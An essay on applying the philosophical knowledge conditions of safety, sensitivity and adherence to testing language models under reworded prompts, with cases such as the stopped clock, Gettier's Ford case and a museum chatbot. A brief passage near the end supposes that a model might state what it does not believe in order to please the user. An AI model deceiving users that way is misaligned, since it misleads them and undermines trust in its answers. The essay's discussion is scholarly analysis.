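# Testing whether language models know: safety, sensitivity and prompt perturbation

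## What safety and sensitivity mean

Safety and sensitivity are conditions that philosophers have placed on knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, and sensitive if the believer would not hold it if it were false. Philosophers developed these conditions for people, to explain why someone who is right by luck does not know. Some researchers now apply them to language models, because a model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the wording changes.

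In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany under one wording of the question and Hamburg under another. They ask whether a model must answer every paraphrase correctly to count as knowing the answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) produced a real case in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They taught a small model, Pythia-410M, the capitals of fictional countries, always in sentences like "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" with the right city 99.5% of the time, but it never gave the right city for the list-style version, "- Capital of X:". Four times as much training did not help, but ending the list-style prompt in "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy from zero to about 95%.

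The gap is this extreme partly because the training presented the facts in only one form, and Jang and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. Still, someone who tried only the first wording would conclude that the model knows its capitals, and the answers would show no sign of the problem.

### Being right by luck

Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, describes looking at a stopped clock, without realising it has stopped, at a moment when its hands happen to show the right time. Russell concluded that one then has a true belief about the time but no knowledge of it. If the clock stopped at midnight and a woman looks at it at noon, she correctly believes that it is noon. She has a decent reason, since clocks are mostly right. But she would have believed the same thing at five to twelve, or at twenty past twelve, and been wrong.

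The idea that a true belief can fall short of knowledge is much older than Russell. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates points out that a jury does not have knowledge if it reaches the right verdict from hearsay or because a clever speaker swayed it. *Epistemic Luck*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a card player who guesses that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts, simply out of fondness for that card, and happens to be right.

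For a long time, the usual remedy was to define knowledge as true belief with a good enough reason behind it. That deals with the card player but not the clock, and in 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases that made the difficulty famous. In one of them, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has sold the car, but Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason to hold it, yet hardly anyone thinks that he knows it.

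Some philosophers responded by looking past the believer's reasons and asking what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently.

### Possible worlds and closeness

They usually put that question in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. In one, the woman reaches the clock two minutes earlier and everything else is much the same; in another, there are no clocks. The more a world resembles the actual one, the closer it is.

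A counterfactual is a statement of the form "if P were true, Q would be true", which philosophers write as P □→ Q. Roughly, it is true when Q holds in all the closest worlds in which P holds. "If I had dropped this glass, it would have broken" is true of a glass held over a stone floor. There are worlds in which the floor is made of foam, but they are too remote to affect whether the statement is true.

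According to *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a world counts as close in questions about knowledge depends largely on the belief, the believer, the time, and the method used to form the belief. A close world can have a different past from the actual world. Suppose a shop displays red shoes under red lamps, and the owner could as easily have put out white ones, which would also have looked red. A customer who glances at the display does not know that the shoes are red, even though the world with the white shoes diverged from ours before she walked in. Nobody has an exact measure of closeness, and the article advises against expecting one.

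### Nozick's four conditions

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of work from 1981, sets four conditions for a person S to know that p. With B(p) for "S believes that p" and ¬ for "not", they are:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p: B(p).
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p: ¬p □→ ¬B(p).
4. If p were true, S would believe that p: p □→ B(p).

Nozick's third condition is usually called sensitivity and his fourth adherence, names that Oxford Bibliographies' *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020) also uses. Nozick says that a true belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth.

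Nozick reads adherence as requiring that S also believe p in the close worlds where p is true. This adds to the conditions that p is true and that S believes it, which concern only the actual world. An example he takes from Gilbert Harman shows why the addition matters. A country's dictator is killed and the first newspapers report it. Then all the media falsely deny it. One person happens to miss every denial and goes on believing the truth. Had he come across a denial, he would have believed it, like everyone else, so Nozick is reluctant to say that he knows. His belief would have changed while the fact stayed the same, which is also what happens with the model that switches to Hamburg.

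Nozick had to add the believer's method to his conditions to handle cases like the following. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. But she clearly knows that he is well, because she has looked at him. Nozick therefore holds the method fixed: if p were false, and S were to use the same method to settle whether p, S would not come to believe p by it. The grandmother meets this condition, because if she had looked at an ill grandson she would not have thought him well. Nozick amends adherence in the same way.

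### Safety in three versions

Safety came later than sensitivity and is now more popular. Sensitivity concerns what the person believes in worlds where the proposition is false, while safety concerns whether the proposition is true in worlds where the person believes it. The three best-known defenders of safety, Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, each define it differently.

Sosa's version, from 1999, is a counterfactual: if S were to believe p, p would be true.

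B(p) □→ p

On David Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals, every true belief would trivially meet the safety condition, because the closest world to the actual world is the actual world itself. Sosa rejects that account, as Nozick did, and takes the condition to cover all the close worlds in which S believes p by the same method. Safety looks like the contrapositive of sensitivity, but counterfactuals are not equivalent to their contrapositives, and a belief can meet one condition and fail the other.

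Williamson's version, from 2000, is that if one knows, "one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Writing K(p) for "S knows that p", this comes to:

K(p) → there is no close world in which B(p) and ¬p

Some of Williamson's other statements of the safety condition also rule out errors about neighbouring propositions, an extension called globalised safety. He does not offer these conditions as a way to decide who knows what. In his view, whether a case is similar enough depends partly on whether we would credit the person with knowledge in that case, so nobody can apply the condition without some prior view about knowledge.

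Pritchard arrives at safety from an analysis of luck. A person whom a sniper's bullet misses by a metre is lucky, and one whom it misses by a centimetre is luckier, because the world in which the bullet hits is closer. Errors in very close worlds should therefore count for more than errors further out. Take the nearby worlds in which S forms a belief on the matter in the same way as in the actual world, call them N, and call the very close ones among them V. Then:

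S's belief is safe if and only if it is true in every world in V and in most worlds in N

Sosa and Williamson allow no error in any close world, while Pritchard allows a few errors in the less close ones. For example, a good clock with a worn gear might stick once in several years. If the worlds in which it stuck last night are close at all, nobody can learn the time from it on Sosa's and Williamson's versions of safety. On Pritchard's version people can, provided that those worlds are few and not among the closest. Anyone who finds that a model gives three wrong answers to a hundred rewordings of a question will have to choose between these views to decide whether the model knows the answer.

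All three, however, allow a belief to be safe even if the person doesn't hold it in some close worlds. Suppose a man sees a car coming and believes that it is coming. In a close world, he has turned his head to watch a squirrel and has no belief about the car. This doesn't make his actual belief unsafe, because he makes no mistake in that world.

In the stopped clock case, the proposition is that it is noon, and the method is reading this clock. The woman's belief is not sensitive, because in the closest worlds where it is not noon, she looks a minute or two earlier or later, the hands still point to twelve, and she still believes that it is noon. Her belief does meet the adherence condition, at least if we hold fixed where the clock stopped, since she would then always read noon from it at noon. If it could easily have stopped at ten past, adherence fails too, because she would then have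 read ten past at noon. Her belief is unsafe on Sosa's version and on Williamson's, because a single close world with a false belief is enough, and there is one in which she reads this clock at two minutes to twelve and believes that it is noon. It is also unsafe on Pritchard's more lenient version, which still allows no error in very close worlds, and a world where she looks two minutes earlier is very close. With a working clock, the hands would have moved, and her belief would pass all of these tests.

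### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes its input text, called the prompt, as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes the probability that this token comes next. After "The capital of Germany is", it might give "Berlin" 90% and "Hamburg" 1%. A procedure called decoding uses these probabilities to pick a token and adds it to the end of the text. The model then computes the next set of probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

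Greedy decoding, the simplest kind, always takes the most probable token. *Taken out of context* (2023) notes that it is deterministic, meaning that the same model and prompt yield the same answer. Other kinds of decoding draw the token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, so the same prompt can yield Berlin on one run and Hamburg on another.

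The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, a large set of numbers (about 410 million in Pythia-410M). Training adjusts the weights over a huge body of text, called the training data, so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. A new wording generally changes the probabilities, even when the question is the same. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that we should expect wording to matter because models are explicitly trained on language, not on ideas.

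The probability a model gives to the correct answer can shift even when the model's answer stays the same. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares four versions of the same physics problem and records the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. For an ideal solver, the drop would be zero. In 12 of 35 sets built around an irrelevant variable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's log-probability dropped by at least 0.5 (natural log), so the probability of the correct answer fell by about 39% or more.

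That work calls the drop "sensitivity", as machine-learning researchers generally do when wording affects a model's output. The word is unfortunate here because sensitivity in Nozick's sense is desirable, since it means that a belief responds to the facts. A model whose answers change with irrelevant wording is sensitive in the machine-learning sense but may well not be in Nozick's.

Every condition above mentions what S believes, and it is not obvious that a language model believes anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a quick argument that models do have beliefs: they correctly answer that Paris is the capital of France, so they know it, and knowing something requires believing it. The paper then rejects this argument as too simple, because learning something by using a model is different from the model knowing it. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer, for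 example, without the thermometer knowing it. Those who test models mostly use the answer as a proxy for the belief, or else try to read something like a belief from the model's internal state. For a model, the method is then a specified combination of weights, prompt type, reasoning and decoding.

### Reworded prompts as nearby worlds

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, come closest to applying the philosophers' conditions. They cite Nozick, Sosa and Williamson for the idea that a belief has better standing the more widely it holds up across alternative circumstances, and they build a series of tests on it. First they give the model the same prompt repeatedly, then they reorder the options or substitute equivalent phrases. If the model's preference changes at either stage, its recommendation gets the lowest grade. Because recommendations may have no correct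 answer, they can test only whether the model's answer persists, whereas with questions about capitals one can also test whether the answer is true.

Vardi and Sedoc do not define which variations are reasonable, and they note that Williamson does not define closeness either. But they insist that one must decide whether a variation is reasonable without checking whether the recommendation stays the same under it. A usable test needs that rule, but the rule is hard to reconcile with Williamson's view that judgments of closeness and judgments of knowledge depend on each other.

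Instead of varying the wording of a claim, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, look at what else a model finds plausible. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief that Oslo is in Norway is less stable.

Rewording is much easier to carry out, though, and the case for it is intuitive. The person who typed "The capital of Germany is" could easily have worded the question differently, just as the woman could easily have looked at the clock two minutes earlier. The comparison is not exact, because looking earlier would have changed the correct time but not her belief, whereas rewording can change the model's answer but not the capital of Germany. The proposal is still to treat the two cases alike. Testers keep the weights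 and decoding fixed, ask the same question in many ways, and treat each wording as a nearby possible world. If the model answers any of them wrongly, that counts against saying that it knew the answer it got right.

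## How safety and sensitivity differ as tests of a model

Asking a model for the capital of Germany in a hundred ways shows how it responds to changes in wording, but not what it would have said if Germany had a different capital. Sensitivity depends on what it would have said in that case. A model can satisfy the safety condition but not the sensitivity condition, or the reverse.

### Why neither condition implies the other

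Sosa's version of safety, B(p) □→ p, is not equivalent to sensitivity, ¬p □→ ¬B(p), because both are counterfactuals. They would be equivalent with the plain "if" of logic textbooks, where "if A then C" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not C then not A". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses David Lewis's example of a party to show why this fails for counterfactuals. Suppose Boris stayed away only because Olga was going, and Olga would have gone whether or not he did. Then it is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But the contrapositive, "If Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone", is false, because without Olga there he would have gone.

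One sentence is about the closest worlds in which Boris goes, and the other is about the closest worlds in which Olga doesn't. Safety and sensitivity differ in the same way, because safety concerns only close worlds, whereas sensitivity concerns the closest world in which p is false, which may be very far away. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, is certain that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation when he took the hemlock. In the nearest world where Socrates was thinking about it, Barrington would still believe that he wasn't. So the belief is extremely safe but not sensitive.

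Alvin Goldman gives a case of the reverse, a belief that is sensitive but unsafe. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to show the correct figure, 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in another close world, the thermometer wrongly shows 38°C and she believes it, so her actual belief is unsafe.

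The son is a slightly awkward device, because Nozick's amended condition considers only worlds in which Mary uses the thermometer and forms a belief one way or the other. We can fix the example by supposing that the thermometer would be right in the nearest world where her temperature is different, and wrong in one a little further off. Whether Mary's belief is sensitive then still depends on how many worlds we check. Barrington points out that Nozick means a neighbourhood of worlds in which p is false, rather than a single world. If that neighbourhood is wide enough to include the false reading of 38°C, her belief is not sensitive.

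### Four answers from one model

Suppose a museum uses a language model to answer visitors' questions. Each prompt includes the museum's web page, which the model reads correctly however the visitor words the question. All four answers in this table are true.

| | Sensitive | Not sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | "An adult ticket costs £12." | "This page is not a forgery with the wrong price on it." |
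| **Not safe** | "The café is open today." | "The lift is working." |

The web page and the ticket desk take their prices from the same list. If a ticket cost £14, the page would show £14 and the model would give that price, so its answer is sensitive. The answer is also safe, because there is no close world in which the model answers £12 and a ticket costs something else.

The museum guards its website well, so a forged page is a remote possibility and the model's answer that the page is not forged is safe. But a good forgery would look just like the real page, so the model would have said the same thing if the page were forged. Its answer is therefore not sensitive.

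The café example has the same structure as the example of Mary's thermometer. The page lists the café's planned holidays, and in the nearest world where the café is shut today, today is a holiday. The model would have read that on the page and said that the café was shut, so its answer is sensitive. But the cook could almost as easily have fallen ill this morning. Nobody updates the page for illness, so the model would have wrongly said that the café was open. A tester who tried only the holiday would have missed this error.

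The lift breaks down most weeks, but nobody ever edits the line on the page that says it is working. If the lift had broken down today, the model would have given the same answer, so its answer is not sensitive. The lift could easily have broken down today, so the answer is not safe either, as in the stopped clock case.

### What sensitivity costs

If a ticket costs £12, then the page that gives the price as £12 is not a forgery with the wrong price on it. So the second answer in the table follows from the first, but only the first is sensitive. If knowledge requires sensitivity, the model could know the price, correctly infer that the page is not such a forgery, and still not know that it isn't.

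This conflicts with a principle called closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* (2001) formulates it as the principle that if someone knows p, and believes q because she knows that p entails q, then she knows q. The best-known case against closure is Fred Dretske's. You are at the zoo, looking at a zebra. If it weren't a zebra, you would be seeing something like an aardvark or an empty cage, so your belief that it is a zebra is sensitive. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule cleverly disguised as one. But if it were a disguised mule, you would still think it was a zebra, so your belief that it isn't a disguised mule is not sensitive.

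Nozick accepted this result and gave up closure, mainly because doing so let him answer the sceptic. The sceptic argues that you don't know that you are not a handless brain in a vat, and that if you knew you had hands, you would know this too, so you don't know that you have hands. Nozick grants the first premise, which many people find hard to deny, and rejects the second. He can then explain why the sceptic seems right about the vat while maintaining that you know you have hands. Piller, in *Beware of Safety*, defends the denial of closure for a different reason, which is that evidence for a claim is not always evidence for what follows from it. Stripes are good evidence that an animal is a zebra, but they are no evidence that it isn't a mule with painted stripes.

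Nozick's denial of closure also goes well beyond sceptical cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he denies that someone who knows "p and q" and infers q from it must know q. It is hard to accept that a model could know that Berlin is the capital of Germany and Paris the capital of France, yet not know the part about Paris. Sherrilyn Roush, who also defends a tracking account, avoids such results by adding closure as a separate rule.

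Safety doesn't have this problem, at least when a conclusion follows from a single premise. If p is true in every close world in which the model says it, then anything p entails is also true in those worlds. That is why the ticket price and the forgery are in the same row of the table.

Closure is less simple with many premises. Suppose a model reasons through 100 steps, with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting them all right is only about 37%. A tester who counts a 1% risk of error as safe would have to call each step safe and the whole chain unsafe. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, responds that safety is not a matter of probability. In ordinary speech, if a man is safe from X's bullets, from Y's and from everyone else's, then he is safe from bullets. That inference would fail if "safe" meant only that the risk was small, because small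 risks add up. Williamson's view keeps closure, but it also means that testers can't infer safety directly from an error rate.

Sensitivity also cannot be used to test beliefs in necessary truths, which are true in every possible world. Because 42 × 17 is 714 in every world, there is no world where it is false in which to check whether the model would stop believing it. Nozick admitted that the condition could not apply to such truths. Plain safety has a similar difficulty, which globalised safety can avoid by counting errors on other calculations.

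Nozick holds the method of forming a belief fixed, but Barrington shows that this can go too far. If we describe the grandmother's method as watching her grandson zip around, we must imagine him ill but zipping around anyway, and she would still believe that he was well. Once the description of the method includes the evidence, no belief is sensitive. The same would happen with the museum's model if we counted the exact text of the prompt as part of its method, because the prompt contains the price. The tester has to hold fixed the practice of answering from the page and let the page change.

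### Knowledge that seems unsafe

Critics of safety argue that people sometimes know things they could easily have been wrong about. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone drinking a glass of water next to a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into the glass, and the drinker would still have believed the water was pure. But she won, and Neta and Rohrbaugh say the drinker knows the water is pure.

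In Juan Comesaña's case, a guest on his way to a Halloween party asks Judy for directions. She tells everyone to take the left-hand road. But if she sees a man called Michael, she must tell him the same thing and then phone the host, who will move the party to a house down the other road. The guest nearly came disguised as Michael, and Judy's directions would then have given him a false belief. He dropped the idea at the last moment, and he seems to know where the party is.

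Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, agrees that knowledge need not be safe but thinks neither case shows this, because the danger had passed by the time each person formed the belief. The woman had already won, and the guest had already decided against the disguise. Similarly, someone who finds her gas mask just as poison gas seeps under the door has had a narrow escape, but she is safe once the mask is on.

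Bogardus therefore offers a case in which the danger remains. Smith arrives at work at 8:22 and reads the time from the world's most accurate clock, which is working perfectly. But someone has left a radioactive isotope beside it, which could decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. The isotope could easily have decayed already, and Smith could easily have arrived a minute or two earlier or later and believed the frozen clock. Bogardus thinks she knows the time anyway.

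Grundmann (2020) argues in *Saving safety from counterexamples* that the answer depends on how we describe the method. Smith's belief is unsafe if her method is to read this clock whatever state it is in. But if her method is to read a properly working clock, the worlds with the frozen clock involve a different method and don't count. Grundmann prefers the second description, since we don't judge a compass by how it behaves next to a strong magnet. He treats Comesaña's guest the same way, counting Judy's sincerity as part of the method. In the water case, he denies that the drinker knows. He likens the drinker to a driver who looks at a real barn just after a demon has tossed a coin to decide whether to turn it into a façade, and he thinks we would deny knowledge to the driver.

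If we build enough of the circumstances into the method, however, this defence makes any true belief safe. Grundmann considers a clock that is accurate for only one minute a day. He doesn't want to say that someone who happens to look during that minute knows the time, and he explains that people intend to rely on a clock that works all day. It is less clear what would play the role of that intention for a language model. One could make Pythia-410M's knowledge of its fictional capitals look safe by defining its method as completing sentences that end in "is". Philosophers have not settled the matter, and Bogardus and Marxen (2013), in *Yes, Safety is in Danger*, raise four objections to a similar defence by Fernando Broncano-Berrocal. A tester can at least specify the method before seeing which answers are wrong.

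### Whether safe beliefs are worth having

Piller objects to safety without relying on such cases. He argues that we want our beliefs to fit the world, much as we want our shoes to fit our feet, and not the other way round. He thinks safety gets this backwards, because testing for it means starting with the belief and looking for worlds that fit it. Piller imagines looking at his watch on the morning of his wedding and seeing that it is ten to nine, when the ceremony is at nine. He badly wants to know the time, but he doesn't want his belief to be true, in this world or in nearby ones.

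His other example is a man who feels insulted only when someone shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever this man believes someone has insulted him, he is right, so these beliefs are safe. But he misses every subtler insult. According to Piller, we should want to be safe from error, which means getting the matter right in the close worlds, whether p is true or false in them. Where p is true in some close worlds and false in others, this amounts to a combination of sensitivity and adherence.

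Anyone who tests models should worry that a model could fail in the same way as the man who misses insults. It might be right every time it warns that two drugs are dangerous together, yet fail to warn about most of the dangerous pairs. Checking the safety of its warnings would never reveal the pairs it missed.

The wedding example is less persuasive when applied to models, because the person who relies on the answer did not form the belief. A visitor who reads that a ticket costs £12 already has the answer, and she has good reason to care whether an answer like this one could easily be false, which is what safety concerns. Someone choosing which model to install has more reason to care about what Piller recommends.

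### Williamson's warning

Williamson lets judgments about knowledge help settle which cases are similar, so he warns against using safety alone to decide who knows what. "If one tried to do that, one would very likely get it wrong", he writes (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He never expected knowledge to have a definition, and he uses safety only to describe how knowledge is structured. In *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), he recalls that as a student he found it depressing how philosophers kept proposing a definition, meeting a counterexample and adding another complication.

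As a result, no counterexample can refute Williamson's version. Judging that Smith knows the time means judging that the worlds with the frozen clock are not similar enough to count. Bogardus leaves Williamson out of his argument for this reason. An article in 3:16 AM on John Hawthorne's criticisms of Williamson makes the same point and adds that the theory is therefore illuminating but not directly testable.

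That seems to be a problem for testing a model for safety. Suppose a model names the right capital under 97 wordings out of 100. That score is compatible both with the model knowing the capital and with it not knowing. If we think it knows, we will say the other three wordings are too remote to matter, and if we think it doesn't, we will say they are close.

The tester also cannot judge closeness by measuring how alike the prompts look. Bogardus borrows an example from Lewis to show that everyday judgments of similarity are a poor guide to closeness. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world after a nuclear holocaust is far less like ours than one in which he pressed the button and a wire failed. Bogardus recommends starting from the counterfactual. For a model, that means asking whether it would have answered falsely if the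 user had worded the question differently, rather than counting the words the two prompts share.

Williamson's warning defeats the most ambitious version of the project, in which a tester enters a list of answers and gets a verdict on whether the model knows, but the tests are still useful. A model's error rate over a stated set of wordings is a fact about the model, whatever knowledge turns out to be. People can also agree, before anyone has seen the answers, that the wordings ordinary users type should count, as Vardi and Sedoc require. If the results then clash with a firm judgment that the model knows, either the judgment or the choice of wordings has to change. Williamson can accept all of this as long as the choice of wordings remains open to question.

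### What to vary

An evaluator tests safety by varying the circumstances in which the model answers, such as the wording, the order of the options or the random sample, and looking for false answers. If the fact itself could easily have been different, as with the café, the evaluator varies it too. The capital of Germany is the same in all the close worlds, so only the circumstances of answering vary. If the model then answers "Hamburg", it falsely believes that Hamburg is the capital, but this counts against its belief that Berlin is the capital only on the globalised version of safety.

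To test sensitivity, an evaluator keeps the wording the same, changes the fact and sees whether the answer changes. This is easy in the museum example, where the evaluator can raise the price to £14 and ask again. The test is much harder for a fact the model learned in training, because the model's weights stay the same when the world changes, and the evaluator has to decide how the changed fact would have reached the model.

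Safety is the right test if the concern is that a user's phrasing will determine the answer, and it is the only option for arithmetic. Sensitivity is better for detecting a model that would give the same answer whatever the facts were, for instance because it is repeating an old price or a popular belief. Rewording the question would not reveal this problem. The museum's model will answer that the lift is working however visitors phrase the question, so its mistake will show only on a day when the lift is broken.

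## What a changed answer shows about knowledge

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?" and "Lyon" to "Which city is France's capital?" On the plain definition of safety, its belief that Paris is the capital is safe despite the changed answer, because Paris is the capital in every close world. The answer "Lyon" is a mistake, but it expresses belief in a different proposition, that Lyon is the capital.

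The flip does violate adherence, because with the second wording Paris is still the capital and the model, using the same method, doesn't believe it. But the flip makes the first answer unsafe only in the globalised sense of safety, which also counts false beliefs in other propositions.

### Why philosophers globalised safety

Philosophers extended safety in this way largely to handle beliefs about mathematics. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone without a calculator tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. He ends up believing the first, which is true in every possible world, so his belief is safe on the plain definition. Yet he clearly doesn't know it, because he could just as easily have believed the second, which is false (the answer is about 47.8).

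Zhao notes in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* that the same problem arises for truths that hold in all nearby worlds but not in every possible world. One such truth is that Paris is the capital of France. Someone who settles on Paris over Lyon by tossing a coin also has a safe belief.

Philosophers disagree about which other propositions to count. Pritchard counts every belief that the person forms on the same basis. Williamson counts beliefs in similar propositions formed on a similar basis. Brian Ball, in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, counts only false answers to the same question. "Lyon" counts against the model on all three versions, but not every error does. For example, 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40 is not an answer to "What is 42 × 17?". The man with the coin therefore has a safe belief on Ball's version, unless we take his question to be which equation is right.

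A model that answered "Paris" to every question about capitals would also pass Ball's test for France. To detect this, a tester would also have to count its answers about Germany and Spain. Pritchard's version would count them if they have the same basis as the answer about France.

Bernecker (2020), in *Against global method safety*, argues that versions of safety that count more propositions, like Pritchard's, are too restrictive. In his example, Mia walks into a football bar and asks a customer how a match ended. The customer knows it was a draw and tells her so. He could easily have told her the score instead, and customers in this bar are always reliable about who won but often wrong about scores. Mia seems to know that the match was a draw, even though she could easily have formed a false belief about the score. A model could similarly be reliable about the century of a battle but unreliable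 about the year. Zhao points out that a defender of safety can reply that the exact score answers a different question.

Zhao's own objection is that no choice of propositions gives the right result in every case. He compares two people who learn something from a speaker who doesn't believe it:

- Roger asks his friend Novak, who works for MI6, whether the service keeps human brains in vats. Novak wrongly thinks it does and wants to hide this, so he says that it doesn't. Roger believes him. Roger's belief is true only because Novak's lie happens to match the facts.
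- Stella, a creationist, teaches her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, because that is what the evidence supports. Her school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches. Her pupils seem to know what she has taught them.

Neither Roger nor the pupils could easily have been wrong about the matter itself, and Novak is reliable on every other topic. But Roger and the pupils could all easily have come to believe, falsely, that the speaker believed what he or she said. If we count that error, Roger's belief is unsafe, as it should be, but so are the pupils' beliefs. If we don't, the pupils' beliefs are safe, but so is Roger's.

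Safety was meant to rule out beliefs that are true by luck, but Roger's belief is true by luck and may still be safe. One could reply that safety is only a necessary condition for knowledge and that his belief may fail another condition, but this concedes that safety doesn't do what it was meant to do. Still, Zhao's dilemma concerns beliefs about what the speaker believes. It is no reason to ignore a false answer to the question the user asked, and a model that switches from "Paris" to "Lyon" has given such an answer.

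### When the model says it doesn't know

Now suppose the model answers "I don't know" to the second wording. It has not formed a false belief about anything, so its original answer can still be safe, even on the globalised version of safety. This is like the man who fails to notice a car because he is watching a squirrel. But the model no longer believes the truth that Paris is the capital, so it fails the adherence condition.

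| Answer to the reworded question | Safety about Paris alone | Globalised safety | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Met | Met | Met |
| "Lyon" | Met | Violated | Violated |
| "I don't know" | Met | Met | Violated |

The last cell depends on which form of adherence we use. Nozick's amended version applies only to cases in which the method leads to a belief one way or the other. It therefore doesn't apply to "I don't know", but "Lyon" still violates it, because a model that believes Lyon is the capital presumably believes that Paris isn't.

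Marking every answer right or wrong hides the difference between a wrong answer and "I don't know". One model might answer "Paris" under 70 wordings and "I don't know" under 30, while another answers "Paris" under 99 and "Lyon" under one. The second would score higher, but if all the wordings are close, only the first would meet Williamson's standard, which allows no errors. Someone who can easily look up the answer might reasonably prefer the first model, because it never gives her a wrong answer. But a model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong either, and it would be useless to her, which is a good reason to report adherence alongside safety.

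Some non-answers are harder to classify, because a model that refuses to discuss a topic may still have a belief about it. Dies and colleagues train a classifier on the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to sort statements into true, false and neither. They treat "neither" as suspended belief.

### What counts as the model's belief

So far, each answer has counted as a belief. A tester could instead identify beliefs with stable dispositions or with internal states, and a changed answer would then mean something different.

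If every output expresses a belief, the model believes in one conversation that the capital of France is Paris and in another that it is Lyon. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein regard this kind of instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest, as one reply, that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs. Taken strictly, this reply makes safety too easy to achieve, because if the other wording would have produced a different agent, the agent that said "Paris" could not have answered that wording wrongly. A tester who accepts the reply should instead ask whether the method all these agents share could easily have produced a false answer.

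On another view, to believe something is to be disposed to speak and act as if it were true. A model that says "Lyon" after a slight rewording may then have no belief about the capital. It would lack knowledge because it lacks a belief, and there would be no belief to test for safety. The more stability we require for belief, the less tests of safety and adherence can add. Suppose a tester discards every fact on which a model wavers, on the grounds that it has no belief there, and then finds that the remaining answers are stable. That stability is not evidence of safety or adherence, because she selected the answers for being stable.

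If beliefs are internal states, a model's answer can change while its belief stays the same. Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply is that a model may say something it doesn't believe, perhaps to please the user, in which case its changing answers are evidence of lying. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, make the more general point that failing at a task doesn't always show a lack of the underlying ability, because something unrelated can interfere. "Lyon" might be such a slip, but someone who says this needs evidence for the belief other than the answers.

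Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four criteria for such evidence, which Millière and Buckner summarise:

- **Accuracy:** the internal state should track the truth.
- **Coherence:** it should be logically consistent.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state should work across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model should actually rely on the state in producing its answers.

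Herrmann and Levinstein argue that current methods don't meet this standard. They tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. Probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had probably learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the training examples.

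*Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of facts that researchers implant in models, uses a shorter list of criteria for belief: generality, robustness and internal representations. The list combines evidence from answers with evidence from inside the model, so a tester doesn't have to choose between them. But because it makes robustness part of belief, a tester who uses it can't also treat robustness as a further requirement for knowledge.

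For most tests, the output is the sensible thing to examine because users see it and act on it, and the answer "Lyon" will mislead them whatever is going on inside the model. However, the result then concerns only the model's answers, and calling them beliefs requires a further inference.

### What counts as its method

The tester also has to specify the model's method. Any method has narrower and broader descriptions, and whether a belief is safe can depend on which one the tester uses. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

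The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which whether someone counts as knowing depends on how we describe her method. She sees a pencil on a desk and walks slowly backwards until it is a blur. Close up, she surely knows that it is a pencil. But if her method is simply looking at it, she could easily have used the same method from across the room and taken it for a pen. To count her as knowing, we have to describe the method more narrowly, as looking from close by. Mistaking the pencil for a pen has the same form as a flip in a model's answer, since the pencil stays a pencil and only her belief changes.

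Suppose a model answers "Paris" however an English speaker words a question about the capital of France, but answers "Lyon" to some wordings in Welsh, and suppose its users could easily have asked in either language. If its method is answering questions about capitals, "Paris" is unsafe in the globalised sense, because the same method also gives the false answer "Lyon". "Paris" is safe if the method is answering questions about capitals in English, even though the weights and the English speaker's answer are the same.

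An even narrower description would count only the exact prompt. With greedy decoding, the same prompt gives the same answer every time, so every correct answer about a stable fact would be safe, even if the model answers wrongly under every other wording. At the other extreme, if the method is described only as using this model, one mistake it could easily make, on any topic, could make all its answers unsafe. Zhao raises the same worry about people, that narrow descriptions count lucky beliefs as safe and broad ones make it very hard to know anything.

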